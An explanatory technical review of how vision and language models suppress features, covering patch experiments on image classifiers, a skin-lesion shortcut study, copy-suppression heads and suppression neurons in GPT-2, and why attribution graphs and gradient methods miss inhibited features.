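A fall in the unit's value is stronger evidence than a negative attribution score. The fall includes effects along every path through the network, even through units that were silent in the original photograph. An attribution score depends on the formula, and some formulas produce many negative numbers that mean little. Hesse and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to channels near the output of ResNet-50, using the ten images that contain each channel's lowest-scoring patches. The average negative attribution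 was 178 on these images and 112 on ten random images. They explained the result on random images as a combination of noise and suppressors that those images happen to contain.

Adding a concept can also reveal more than removing one. Suppose either of two inhibitors is enough to silence a unit, as in ReLU(p − q − r). If a picture contains p and both inhibitors, removing one inhibitor leaves the output at 0, but adding either one to a picture that contains only p lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removal may also be incomplete. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), image encoders may infer a concept from its surroundings after its pixels are removed. For example, a duck with its eye painted over might still activate an eye detector in a later layer.

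### Finding candidates by minimisation

An experimenter first needs to know what to add. Ordinary feature visualization looks for the picture that gives a unit its highest value. Hesse and colleagues reverse the search and look for

x̂ = arg min z(x)

where z is the unit's pre-activation and x ranges over possible pictures. They use the pre-activation because a ReLU would give every silent picture the same value of zero.

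The search can generate a picture from noise or go through real photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes the trade-off for pictures that excite a unit, and it should also apply to pictures that inhibit one. Generating a picture helps separate what affects the unit from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. But without constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that never occurs in real images. A generated picture may also show only one aspect of a feature. One unit's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, but more varied pictures showed that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur.

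For their ImageNet tests, Hesse and colleagues took patches from real photographs. They moved a 48-by-48-pixel window across each image in steps of 16 pixels and, for each channel, kept the eight patches that produced its lowest values. These patches contain no artificial noise, but a patch with a duck's eye will usually contain feathers too.

### The patch experiment

Hesse and colleagues then tested whether these patches suppress a channel when something else in the image excites it. For every channel in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images with the highest activation and pasted one patch into a random corner of each. They did this for VGG19, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows the mean activation over all images and channels.

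| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Any pasted patch covers part of the photograph and adds unnatural edges. The random patches control for both effects, and in VGG19 they lowered the mean by only 0.30. The least activating patches lowered it by another 1.74, and this further drop must come from the patches' content. The difference from random patches was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, nearly all channels of ResNet-50, and 615 of the 768 units of the transformer.

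However, these results do not establish that the patches cancelled the excitation from the rest of the picture. A channel in VGG19 or ResNet-50 has a value at every position, and Hesse and colleagues averaged these values. Some of the averages in their further tests are negative, so they must have measured the channels before the final ReLU. An average of this kind can fall for two reasons, as in this invented channel with four positions:

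| Picture | Values at the four positions | Mean | Mean after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 4, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The patch changes only its own position | 8, 4, 0, −8 | 1 | 3 |
| The patch suppresses the response to the object | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mean falls from 3 to 1 in both cases, but in the second row a ReLU would remove the whole effect.

Some of the paper's other measurements suggest that patches often change little beyond their own position. Hesse and colleagues repeated the VGG19 test with patches 32 and 64 pixels wide. Compared with random patches, the least activating ones lowered the mean by 0.70 at 32 pixels, 1.74 at 48 and 2.79 at 64. These drops are roughly proportional to patch area, as they would be if each part of the patch added its own negative value to the mean. The evidence is weak, though, because stronger suppression by larger patches could produce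 the same pattern.

The early layers of ResNet-50 give clearer evidence. At the end of the first of its four stages, each value depends on a region only about 35 pixels wide, so a patch in the corner cannot affect the response to an object in the middle. Yet the mean was 0.02 with the least activating patches and 0.07 with random ones. In the final layer, each value depends on a much larger part of the image, so suppression at a distance is possible, but the mean does not show how much occurred.

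The effect was weaker in the two middle stages, where the least activating patches lowered the mean from 0.45 to 0.38 in one and from 0.24 to 0.18 in the other. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these layers build features mainly from what is present, while the last layers rule out alternatives. They measured each stage before the network adds the values from its skip connections, so the measurements may miss suppression that earlier layers pass on.

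The transformer result is even harder to interpret. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest value among the tokens instead of the average, so a patch with a very low value of its own lowers this minimum even if every other token stays the same.

### Do the suppressors change predictions?

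Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression affects a network's predicted class. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel near the output and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% with random patches.

Most of these changes probably had little to do with suppression, because a patch that shows another animal is also evidence for that animal. Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the test without letting any unit's activation rise above its original level. The prediction then changed for 8.2% of images with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. This is much better evidence of functional suppression than the averages, because it shows an effect on the network's final decision, but the effect is far smaller than the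 headline figure of 84%. They consider the estimate conservative because they chose the patches for only one channel per image.

Both tests use unnatural images. A patch in the corner may miss a suppressor that works only in a particular position, such as an eye just above a yellow bill. It may also combine things that never appear together in photographs. The study appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026, and there seems to be no independent replication or published criticism of the patch experiment yet.

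### Why a logical NOT need not suppress anything

Mu and Andreas (2020) had already described units in terms of absent concepts in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They looked for logical formulas that match where a unit fires, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied a ResNet-18 scene classifier, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using photographs in which people had labelled the contents of every pixel.

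A unit counts as firing on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation is highest. Each formula is scored by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels where the unit fires and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one holds. The search starts with single concepts and repeatedly extends the ten best formulas.

Suppose a unit fires on 100 pixels, 80 of which show water, and the photographs contain 180 pixels of water in total. The formula "water" scores 80 / 200 = 0.4. If 100 of the water pixels are blue and the unit fires on only 5 of those, "water AND NOT blue" is true for 80 pixels, and the unit fires on 75 of them. This formula scores 75 / 105, or about 0.71, so the search ranks it above "water".

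Blue does not necessarily suppress this unit. The unit may respond to the green and brown of murky water, in which case blue water fails to excite it. Blue water may even excite it moderately, since a pixel outside the top 0.5% can still have a positive activation. Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on their explanations as proof of cause.

Hesse and colleagues checked the difference by pasting in patches that contain the concept after NOT. In the VGG19 channels where the search found such a concept, the mean was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The concepts therefore had almost no effect beyond that of pasting in a random patch.

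The allowed formulas also limit what the method can find. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the usual operators, OR, AND and AND NOT, always return false when both inputs are false. Formulas built from them can exclude some cases of a concept that is present, as in "water AND NOT blue", but they cannot describe a unit that fires by default, such as ReLU(1 − e), which encodes the absence of an eye.

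Some of Mu and Andreas's interventions come closer to testing suppression. Their unit for water that is not blue supports the class "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a photograph blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". But they report the change in prediction, which could also have come from units that respond to blue water and support "grotto".

### Related breeds

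Hesse and colleagues examined the patches that least activate channels near the output of ResNet-50. They looked at channels that contribute at least 5% of the total attribution for some class, and compared each channel's most activating patches from that class with its least activating patches from the whole validation set.

In their examples, the least activating patches often come from closely related classes. One channel supports "Border Collie", and its least activating patches show Leonbergers, a much larger breed that also has long hair. This makes sense because the network has to tell over a hundred breeds apart, and fur and a snout are weak evidence for a Border Collie. The absence of a Leonberger's features strengthens that evidence. Hesse and colleagues suggest that using absent features in this way could help the network recognise a Border Collie whose snout is partly hidden,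 but they did not test this.

These examples illustrate the pattern more than they measure it. For each channel, Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to show a single concept. In at least two of the three channels, the full set of eight shows several concepts, so a channel is not always one feature with one suppressor. Hesse and colleagues argue that the pattern is unlikely to be chance because ImageNet has so many possible class pairs. But roughly 12% of its classes are dog breeds, so eight random images would include at least one dog about 64% of the time. A better test would count related classes across all the important channels, without selecting patches.

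### The dispute over the most inhibiting images

Hamblin and colleagues had argued two years earlier that the images that most inhibit a feature reveal little about it. Their main reason is that the ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so how negative a value is makes no difference to the rest of the network. They also note that these images often have no visible relation to the feature. Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, treat these images as the natural place to look for suppressors.

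The patch results weaken the objection about the ReLU. Even if an image's extreme value makes no difference to the network, the image can still contain something that suppresses the feature in other images. Hesse and colleagues put content from these images into pictures that excite the channel, where suppression could matter. The test that prevented activations from rising shows that some of the effect reaches the network's decision.

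But the content that lowers a unit most need not be what the network normally uses to prevent mistakes. Suppose a banana unit computes

ReLU(2c − 3e − 6s)

where c measures a yellow curve, e an eye and s snow. The training photographs include many ducks' bills with eyes but no yellow curves in snow. The least activating pictures show snow, and pasting snow onto a banana does silence the unit. Yet in the training photographs only the eye ever prevents a mistake. The weight for snow could be −1 or −10 without changing the output on any of them, so its size says little about what the network learned to do.

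A search for maximally tense images, real photographs that excite and inhibit a feature at once, would find the ducks in this example. Minimisation instead searches for whatever could suppress a unit most strongly. Both searches may find Leonbergers, which share many features with Border Collies and probably excite some of the same inputs. Measuring E⁺ and E⁻ on the least activating patches would show whether they excite those inputs. Neither group compared the two searches on the same units.

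The patch experiment does not address the objection about people, because it involves no human judgements. But even if people cannot predict which images inhibit a feature, as in Hamblin and colleagues' experiment, those images could still be easy to describe once someone sees them.

Work on monkeys supports this possibility. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later area. They used neural networks trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses, so they could test 1.2 million photographs. A language model read captions of the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses and summarised what they had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the summary, and Lad and colleagues adjusted each picture's position, size and angle to lower the response further.

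| Area | Neurons tested | Below the 5th percentile with new pictures | Below the 5th percentile with random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The percentiles refer to each neuron's predicted responses to natural photographs, and the random pictures went through the same adjustments. In V4, then, the least activating photographs usually share something that can be described in words. Descriptions worked less well in V1, perhaps because exact angles and the spacing of fine lines are hard to describe. Hamblin and colleagues' participants showed the opposite trend and did best in the first layer. The tasks differ, though, and an inhibiting image that looks like the exciting one with reversed colours is easy to recognise without describing it in words.

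Lad and colleagues also accept part of the objection to inhibiting images. They excluded 39 of the 205 neurons in V4 and 95 of the 438 in V1 because those neurons were quiet for most photographs, and a low response is informative only if the neuron has some baseline activity to suppress. Many ReLU units resemble the excluded neurons. InceptionV1's curve detector fires on only 11% of images, so it is normal for a picture to leave it silent. Pasting patches into images that excite the unit solves this problem by supplying the missing activity. Lad and colleagues did not do that, and they tested their new pictures on the model neurons, not on the monkeys.

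### How a model can use the absence of a patch

An overlooked suppressor can matter when someone tries to remove a bias from a model. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, images of benign lesions often contain colourful patches, and a classifier may use the patches instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They used 1,168 training images, half benign and half malignant, and a ResNet-50 without bias terms.

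One existing remedy adds a penalty during training for any attribution to the patch. The usual penalty covers only the score for the correct class. Since only benign images have patches, it discourages the model from using the patch to raise the "benign" score, but a model can get around it. Let p be 1 if there is a patch and 0 if not, and suppose the model learned

benign = 2

malignant = 4 − 4p

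With a patch the scores are 2 and 0, and the model answers "benign". Without one they are 2 and 4, and it answers "malignant". The patch decides every case, yet its attribution for "benign" is zero, so the penalty is zero as well. The malignant score encodes the absence of the patch. (A constant supplies the 4 here, but in a network without bias terms the skin in every photograph could do the same.)

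Non-target attribution, which explains a class on images of another class, exposes this. On a benign image with a patch, Integrated Gradients from a blank baseline gives the patch a score of −4 for "malignant". Hesse and colleagues therefore penalised the size of the patch's attribution for both classes:

loss = classification error + λ × (A_benign + A_malignant)

Each A is the average absolute attribution within the patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When they penalised only the correct class, they doubled its term to keep the comparison fair. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes and five training runs.

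| Penalty during training | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Correct class only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Both classes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without a penalty, the model classified nearly every lesion without a patch as malignant, so it was right about half the time when there were no patches and almost never when they were on the wrong class. Penalising both classes raised accuracy on images without patches to 0.81, matching a model trained without the bias. The improvement over the usual penalty was small on those images but large when the patches were on the wrong class.

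Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their method largely removes the bias seems too generous. Their best model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% with one, so adding a patch still caused it to miss many cancers. Yet the patch received only 8% of the attribution on these images. The training penalty had directly reduced the attribution, which fell further than the patch's actual influence. Here too, adding a patch and checking whether the prediction changes is the safer test.

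Penalising both classes also worked better in two variations. When only half of the training samples had the bias, accuracy under the inverted bias was 0.46 with the usual penalty and 0.64 with the extended one. With a vision transformer, the gain was much smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60.

Hesse and colleagues knew what the suppressor was in this experiment, so they could also use it to check their method of pasting patches. Malignant images without a patch had a mean "malignant" score of −0.06. Adding the artificial patch as in the training data lowered it to −0.73, and pasting in the least activating patches lowered it to −0.98. In the green-pixel classifier, both methods lowered the mean score for "no green" from 0.22 to −0.11. Pasting patches thus changed the score in the right direction in both cases, but exaggerated the effect in the skin images.

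To apply the correction elsewhere, someone has to already suspect the patches and mark them in each image. Hesse and colleagues also chose λ by its accuracy on unbiased images, which may not be available. The second attribution roughly doubled the computation needed to train with two classes, and the computation grows with the number of classes. To reduce it, they suggest first using minimisation to find likely suppressors, then computing non-target attributions only for images that contain them.

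The artificial bias is also cleaner than the real one. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied real colour charts in ISIC images, which made a VGG16 classifier's predictions unreliable. The editorial *Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning Approaches* reports that Nauta and colleagues could largely remove the shortcut by inserting charts into all the images. This method needs no attribution scores, and it stops a model from using either the presence or the absence of a chart to predict the diagnosis, because every image has one.

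## Suppression in language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers, which keep a running sum, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Every layer reads this sum and adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The units of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which this literature calls neurons, process the information at one position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a vector for each token in its vocabulary to get that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

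Features in language models often share neurons, so researchers train transcoders. A transcoder imitates an MLP but has far more units, only a few of which are active at a time. An attribution graph shows how these units, also called features, affect one another and the output on a single prompt.

### Lowering the score of an output word

Suppression is easiest to measure when its target is an output word. The outputs of all layers add up, so researchers can split a word's score into signed contributions. If a head lowers the score for "love" by 2, its contribution is −2, and there is no ReLU between the head and the score that could hide it. A normalisation step comes before the scores, but researchers usually treat its scale as fixed.

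*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer. This one turned out to suppress words that the model was about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

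The head acts strongly only if earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. This resembles inhibition in a ReLU unit, which matters only when something excites the unit. Unlike a ReLU unit's output, though, a word's score can fall below zero.

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. In a simplified test of what the head attends to, a predicted token's strongest match was the same token in 95.7% of cases. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten it suppressed most 78% of the time.

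To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its direct output. They kept only the part that lowers the score of the attended word, and only for the 5% of earlier words that the model predicted most strongly. They then compared the resulting shift in the model's predictions with the shift from replacing the head's whole direct output by its average:

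effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the whole output replaced)

If the two shifts were 0.023 and 0.1, the result would be 77%. The measured value was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most.

The reason the head formed is less clear. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may have formed to moderate the model's confidence. It may also have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker copy suppression in the Pythia family of models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

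### Neurons that suppress words

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons with a similar role. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by a token's vector shows how the neuron changes that token's score. A suppression neuron leaves most scores almost unchanged and lowers those of a few related tokens, such as ones that contain an opening bracket.

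In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starts, neurons that raise the scores of related tokens became more common after the middle of the network. At the very end of the network, the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

These neurons fire far more often when the next token is one that they suppress. For instance, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before a year. Someone who looked only at the text that activates it would probably conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines them with neurons that promote years to get a better-calibrated estimate.

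They also found a neuron in the last layer whose effect would be almost invisible to an attribution method that holds the normalisation scale fixed. Its output vector is large but has very little direct effect on the scores. When they raised its activation, the normalisation divided everything else by a larger number. If this halved two scores of 4 and 2, for example, the probability of the first word would fall from 0.88 to 0.73. The neuron makes the leading word less likely without directly subtracting much from that word's score.

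### Neurons that weaken what they read

A neuron can also suppress a direction in the residual stream before the model computes any scores. Gerstner and Schütze looked for such neurons by comparing the directions that a neuron reads with the direction it writes. In the gated models they studied, a neuron adds

Swish(g · x) × (u · x) × w

to the residual stream. Here x is the normalised residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two reading vectors, and w is its output vector. Suppose u has length 1 and w = −0.1u. If the gate value g · x is 2 and u · x is 1, the neuron adds −0.176u, so it weakens the direction it read. If u · x is −1, it adds +0.176u, which also moves the amount of u towards zero.

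In all 12 models, the median cosine between u and w was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of neurons wrote to a direction that they also read (cosine above 0.5 or below -0.5). In some early-middle layers, the share reached half. More than 80% of these neurons strengthened the direction under the control of a separate gate. Clear cases of weakening were much rarer and occurred mostly in later layers.

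Where a model weakens its features depends on its architecture, and older models without gates differ from gated ones. Gerstner and Schütze point out that GPT-2 has most of its weakening neurons in earlier layers, although its suppression neurons are concentrated at the end. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) studied OPT, a family of models with ReLU neurons, and found neurons that detect a particular token and then remove information about it from the residual stream.

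Weights alone don't show how much a neuron weakens a feature on real text. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet removed the neurons to test their role. They suggest only tentatively that the late ones clear away information the model no longer needs.

### Why removing a suppressor may change little

Ablation, which removes a component or replaces its output with an average, can understate how much the component suppresses a feature, because later components respond to the change. Suppose the score for "love" is 4, and two copy-suppressing heads act in sequence, each subtracting half of the score it receives. The first subtracts 2 and the second subtracts 1, which leaves 1. Without the first head, the second receives 4 and subtracts 2, which leaves 2. Ablating the first head therefore raises the final score by only 1, although its direct contribution was −2.

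McDougall and colleagues found that a second head of this kind, in GPT-2 Small's last layer, compensates for the first. In one test, they left the first head's direct output in place but hid it from later components. The second head then suppressed words that the first had already suppressed. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose about twice as much as when the second head still received the first head's output. The overall shift in predictions, though, was about the same in both cases.

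Ablation can also make an excitatory component look less important than it is. McDougall and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands some milk to somebody, whom GPT-2 Small correctly names as "John". Three heads do most of the work of copying the right name. When the experimenters ablated them, the negative heads had less to suppress, so they stopped lowering the score for "John" as much. They measured each later head's share of the compensation as

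(contribution after ablation − contribution before) / (total change over all later heads)

The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads compensated by starting to copy the name themselves. McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain what controls either response, because each depended on more than the direction for the predicted name.

Freezing the later components gives a better estimate of what one component does by itself. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that they had to alter roughly 3–10% of the attention heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it from repeating a name. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. But freezing does not predict what the whole model would do if the component were actually removed.

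### Known names and "can't answer" features

A suppressed internal feature is harder to find because an inactive feature contributes nothing to later layers. The clearest example comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers used attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

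When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of this person. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Training the model as an assistant had apparently taught it to hold back such guesses.

The graph for the question contains a group of "can't answer" features that promote the apology. Features that are generally active in chat conversations excite this group, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names excite it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, weakening or silencing them, and the model answers "Basketball".

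By Hesse and colleagues' definition, the "can't answer" features encode the absence of a known answer in this context. Their positive potential comes from features present in nearly every conversation, so it is almost as reliable as a bias term.

The researchers tested this by changing the features' activations directly.

| Question | Change to the model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Apologises |
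| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain answer, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Still does not refuse |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a well-known paper by other people |
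| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually refuses |

The question about Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, suggests how some hallucinations arise. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked information about which papers Karpathy had written. For a less familiar researcher, the "known answer" features stayed inactive and the model responded that it did not know.

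The interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and activating the "unknown name" features did not have the expected effect. The circuit is therefore only part of the explanation. Work with sparse autoencoders on other language models supports the general idea, having found directions for known and unknown names that could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders came from a model without chat training but also worked on the chat version, so chat training may have reused an existing mechanism.

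### Why attribution graphs leave out silenced features

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the effect of one unit of s on the pre-activation of t. On a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues treat attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants. The edges into a feature then add up to its pre-activation, and negative edges show inhibition.

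Suppose the general chat features contribute 3 to a "can't answer" feature, and an active "known answer" feature contributes −5.

| Question | "Known answer" feature | Pre-activation of "can't answer" | Activation of "can't answer" | Inhibition in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Inactive | 3 | 3 | No, because the suppressor has no node |
| Michael Jordan | Active | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 | No, because the suppressed feature has no node |

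Neither graph contains the inhibitory edge. If the inhibition were only −2, the feature would still be active at 1 and the edge would appear. Attribution graphs can therefore show inhibition that weakens a feature but leave out inhibition that turns it off completely.

Adding every inactive feature to a graph would be impractical, because a graph is readable only because few features are active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

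Even if inhibition appears in a graph, its sign is lost when Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output. They either take the absolute value of each edge weight or set negative weights to zero, then scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If a feature receives edges of 3 and −2, taking absolute values gives them shares of 0.6 and 0.4, while zeroing negative weights gives them shares of 1 and 0. Taking absolute values keeps the inhibiting node in the ranking, but its score alone does not show whether it excites or inhibits.

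### Looking for features that could have been active

The researchers found the "can't answer" circuit by comparing prompts that differ in one important respect. They took features that were active on either the Batkin or the Jordan prompt and examined them on both. This comparison helps reveal suppressed features, but it requires some idea of what to vary. When a model gives an unexpected answer, researchers may not know which similar prompt would activate the suppressed feature.

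Ameisen and colleagues propose a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. The "can't answer" feature above has a pre-activation of −2 for Jordan. Removing the inhibitory edge of −5 would raise it to 3, so the search would find it. A feature with no excitatory input would stay inactive, so the search would exclude it.

Such a search could still miss a feature with several strong inhibitors. If the feature received excitation of 3 and two "known answer" features contributed −5 each, its pre-activation would be −7, and removing either inhibitor would raise it only to −2. The real circuit has groups of such inhibitors. Comparing total excitation and inhibition, as Hamblin and colleagues do for tense images, would avoid the problem in this example, because the totals of 3 and 10 would show that the feature would have been active without the inhibition.

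Researchers can also study the weights between features without choosing a prompt. But with millions of features, many of these weights reflect interference and have no useful role. Researchers can filter them by keeping only the weights between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this discards important inhibition. If a "known answer" feature completely turns off a "can't answer" feature every time, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the weight between them. The filter would keep a weaker inhibitory weight that only reduced the feature's activation.

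The graphs also miss suppression that acts through attention, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that partly switch off an attention head by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. For the median head, the output from this marker was about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. In one example, removing such a neuron's positive activation reduced attention to the marker and increased the head's output. A graph with fixed attention patterns would not attribute this suppression to the neuron.

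In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to cover attention. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. Negative contributions can help explain why an attention head did not attend to a position. But positions also compete for attention, so one can lose attention because another gained it. Finding the important inhibitory effects still required manual inspection.

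### Attribution patching and RelP

Researchers also use gradients to search for important components without building a transcoder. Attribution patching compares a prompt x with a second prompt x′ that should lead to a different answer. For a component with activation v, the score is

[v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m/∂v

where m is the output of interest. This estimates how much m would change if v took its value from the other prompt. One backward pass gives scores for every component, which is much faster than testing them one at a time.

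Like other gradient-based estimates, this one can miss a large effect that passes through an inactive ReLU unit. It also adds up effects along different paths. If a head raises a word's score by 3 directly but causes a later head to lower it by 2.9, the total effect is only 0.1, and a small error in estimating either effect could reverse the total's sign.

AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects some of these errors. It recalculates attention probabilities instead of relying on their gradient. It also repeats the backward pass with the gradient through a different layer removed each time, so two paths are less likely to cancel in every pass. But this second correction averages absolute values, so the final score can identify an important component without showing whether it excites or suppresses.

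RelP instead changes the backward pass, replacing each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the current input. For example, Swish(z) equals z × σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. RelP treats σ(z) as a constant, so each input to the unit gets credit in proportion to its contribution to z. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

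The table shows how inhibition affects a single Swish unit with an excitation of 2 and no gate. The actual effect is the unit's output minus its output without the inhibition.

| Inhibition | Pre-activation | Actual effect | Gradient times input | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.03 | −0.93 | −0.73 |
| −4 | −2 | −2.00 | 0.36 | −0.48 |
| −8 | −6 | −1.78 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

RelP gives the inhibition the right sign in all three cases, whereas smooth nonlinearities cause gradient times input to reverse it in two. But the RelP score approaches zero as the inhibition becomes stronger, even though the actual effect stays large.

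Arora and colleagues tested RelP on subject-verb agreement. For a sentence beginning "The parents", m is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". They kept the neurons with the highest attribution, replaced the activations of all others with averages, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Keeping about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results. RelP needed one backward pass and did better in almost all settings than Integrated Gradients, which used ten.

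These results show that RelP finds neurons that control the answer, but they are weak evidence that it finds suppressors, because a selection without any suppressors can score perfectly on both measures. The first measure, faithfulness, is the share of m that remains when only the selected neurons keep their normal activations. The second, completeness (different from the completeness of attribution scores), is the share that remains when only the other neurons keep theirs, and it should be zero. Suppose excitatory neurons contribute 6 in total and suppressors contribute −2, so m is 4. A selection of excitatory neurons that contributes 4 has a perfect faithfulness of 1. The remaining neurons contribute 2 − 2 = 0, so completeness is perfect too.

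Because m is the score for "are" minus the score for "is", a neuron raises m by 2 whether it lowers the score for "is" by 2 or raises the score for "are" by 2. Researchers therefore need to look at each score separately to find suppression of a word.

### What smooth and gated neurons change

In a gated neuron, a closed gate (one with a value of zero or below) can let a small signal through with its sign reversed, as in OLMo-7B's "again" unit. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) shows that these small signals have a large combined effect.

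They were investigating a 2025 finding by Patrawala and colleagues that neighbouring layers in many language models partly cancel each other's output. Patrawala and colleagues suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. If so, the negative contributions would show which features the model suppresses.

A simpler mechanism can produce the same cancellation. A neuron that reads and writes the same direction strengthens it at a gate value of 2, where Swish gives 1.76, but slightly weakens it at a gate value of −1, where Swish gives −0.27. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Most neurons in the middle layers read and wrote the same direction, so many of them were slightly weakening what they read.

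To measure the combined effect, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed one layer's output from the input of the next MLP and checked how much less the MLP wrote against that output. On average, a gated MLP cancelled 15% to 46% of a direction it read, although it amplified a fifth to a third of directions. The MLP weakened the same layer's output from another token as much or more, so the cancellation was not specific to what the previous layer had just written.

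An experiment by Dam and Gopalakrishnan supports this explanation. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. After corrections for a few unusually large values and shared components, the average cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to 0.021, while in a control model with the normal activation function it was still −0.170. The result was similar for Llama-3.2-1B. Both altered models predicted text worse than their controls, so the negative values may be useful even if they do not select features to reject.

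A negative contribution from a later layer is therefore weak evidence of targeted suppression in a gated model. The evidence would be better if the layer weakened one feature much more than comparable directions. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small meets a stricter standard, because it lowers the score of the word that earlier layers predicted. The same leak affects ablations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, when one layer's output was removed, the next MLP restored about a third of it on average, without any specialised backup component.

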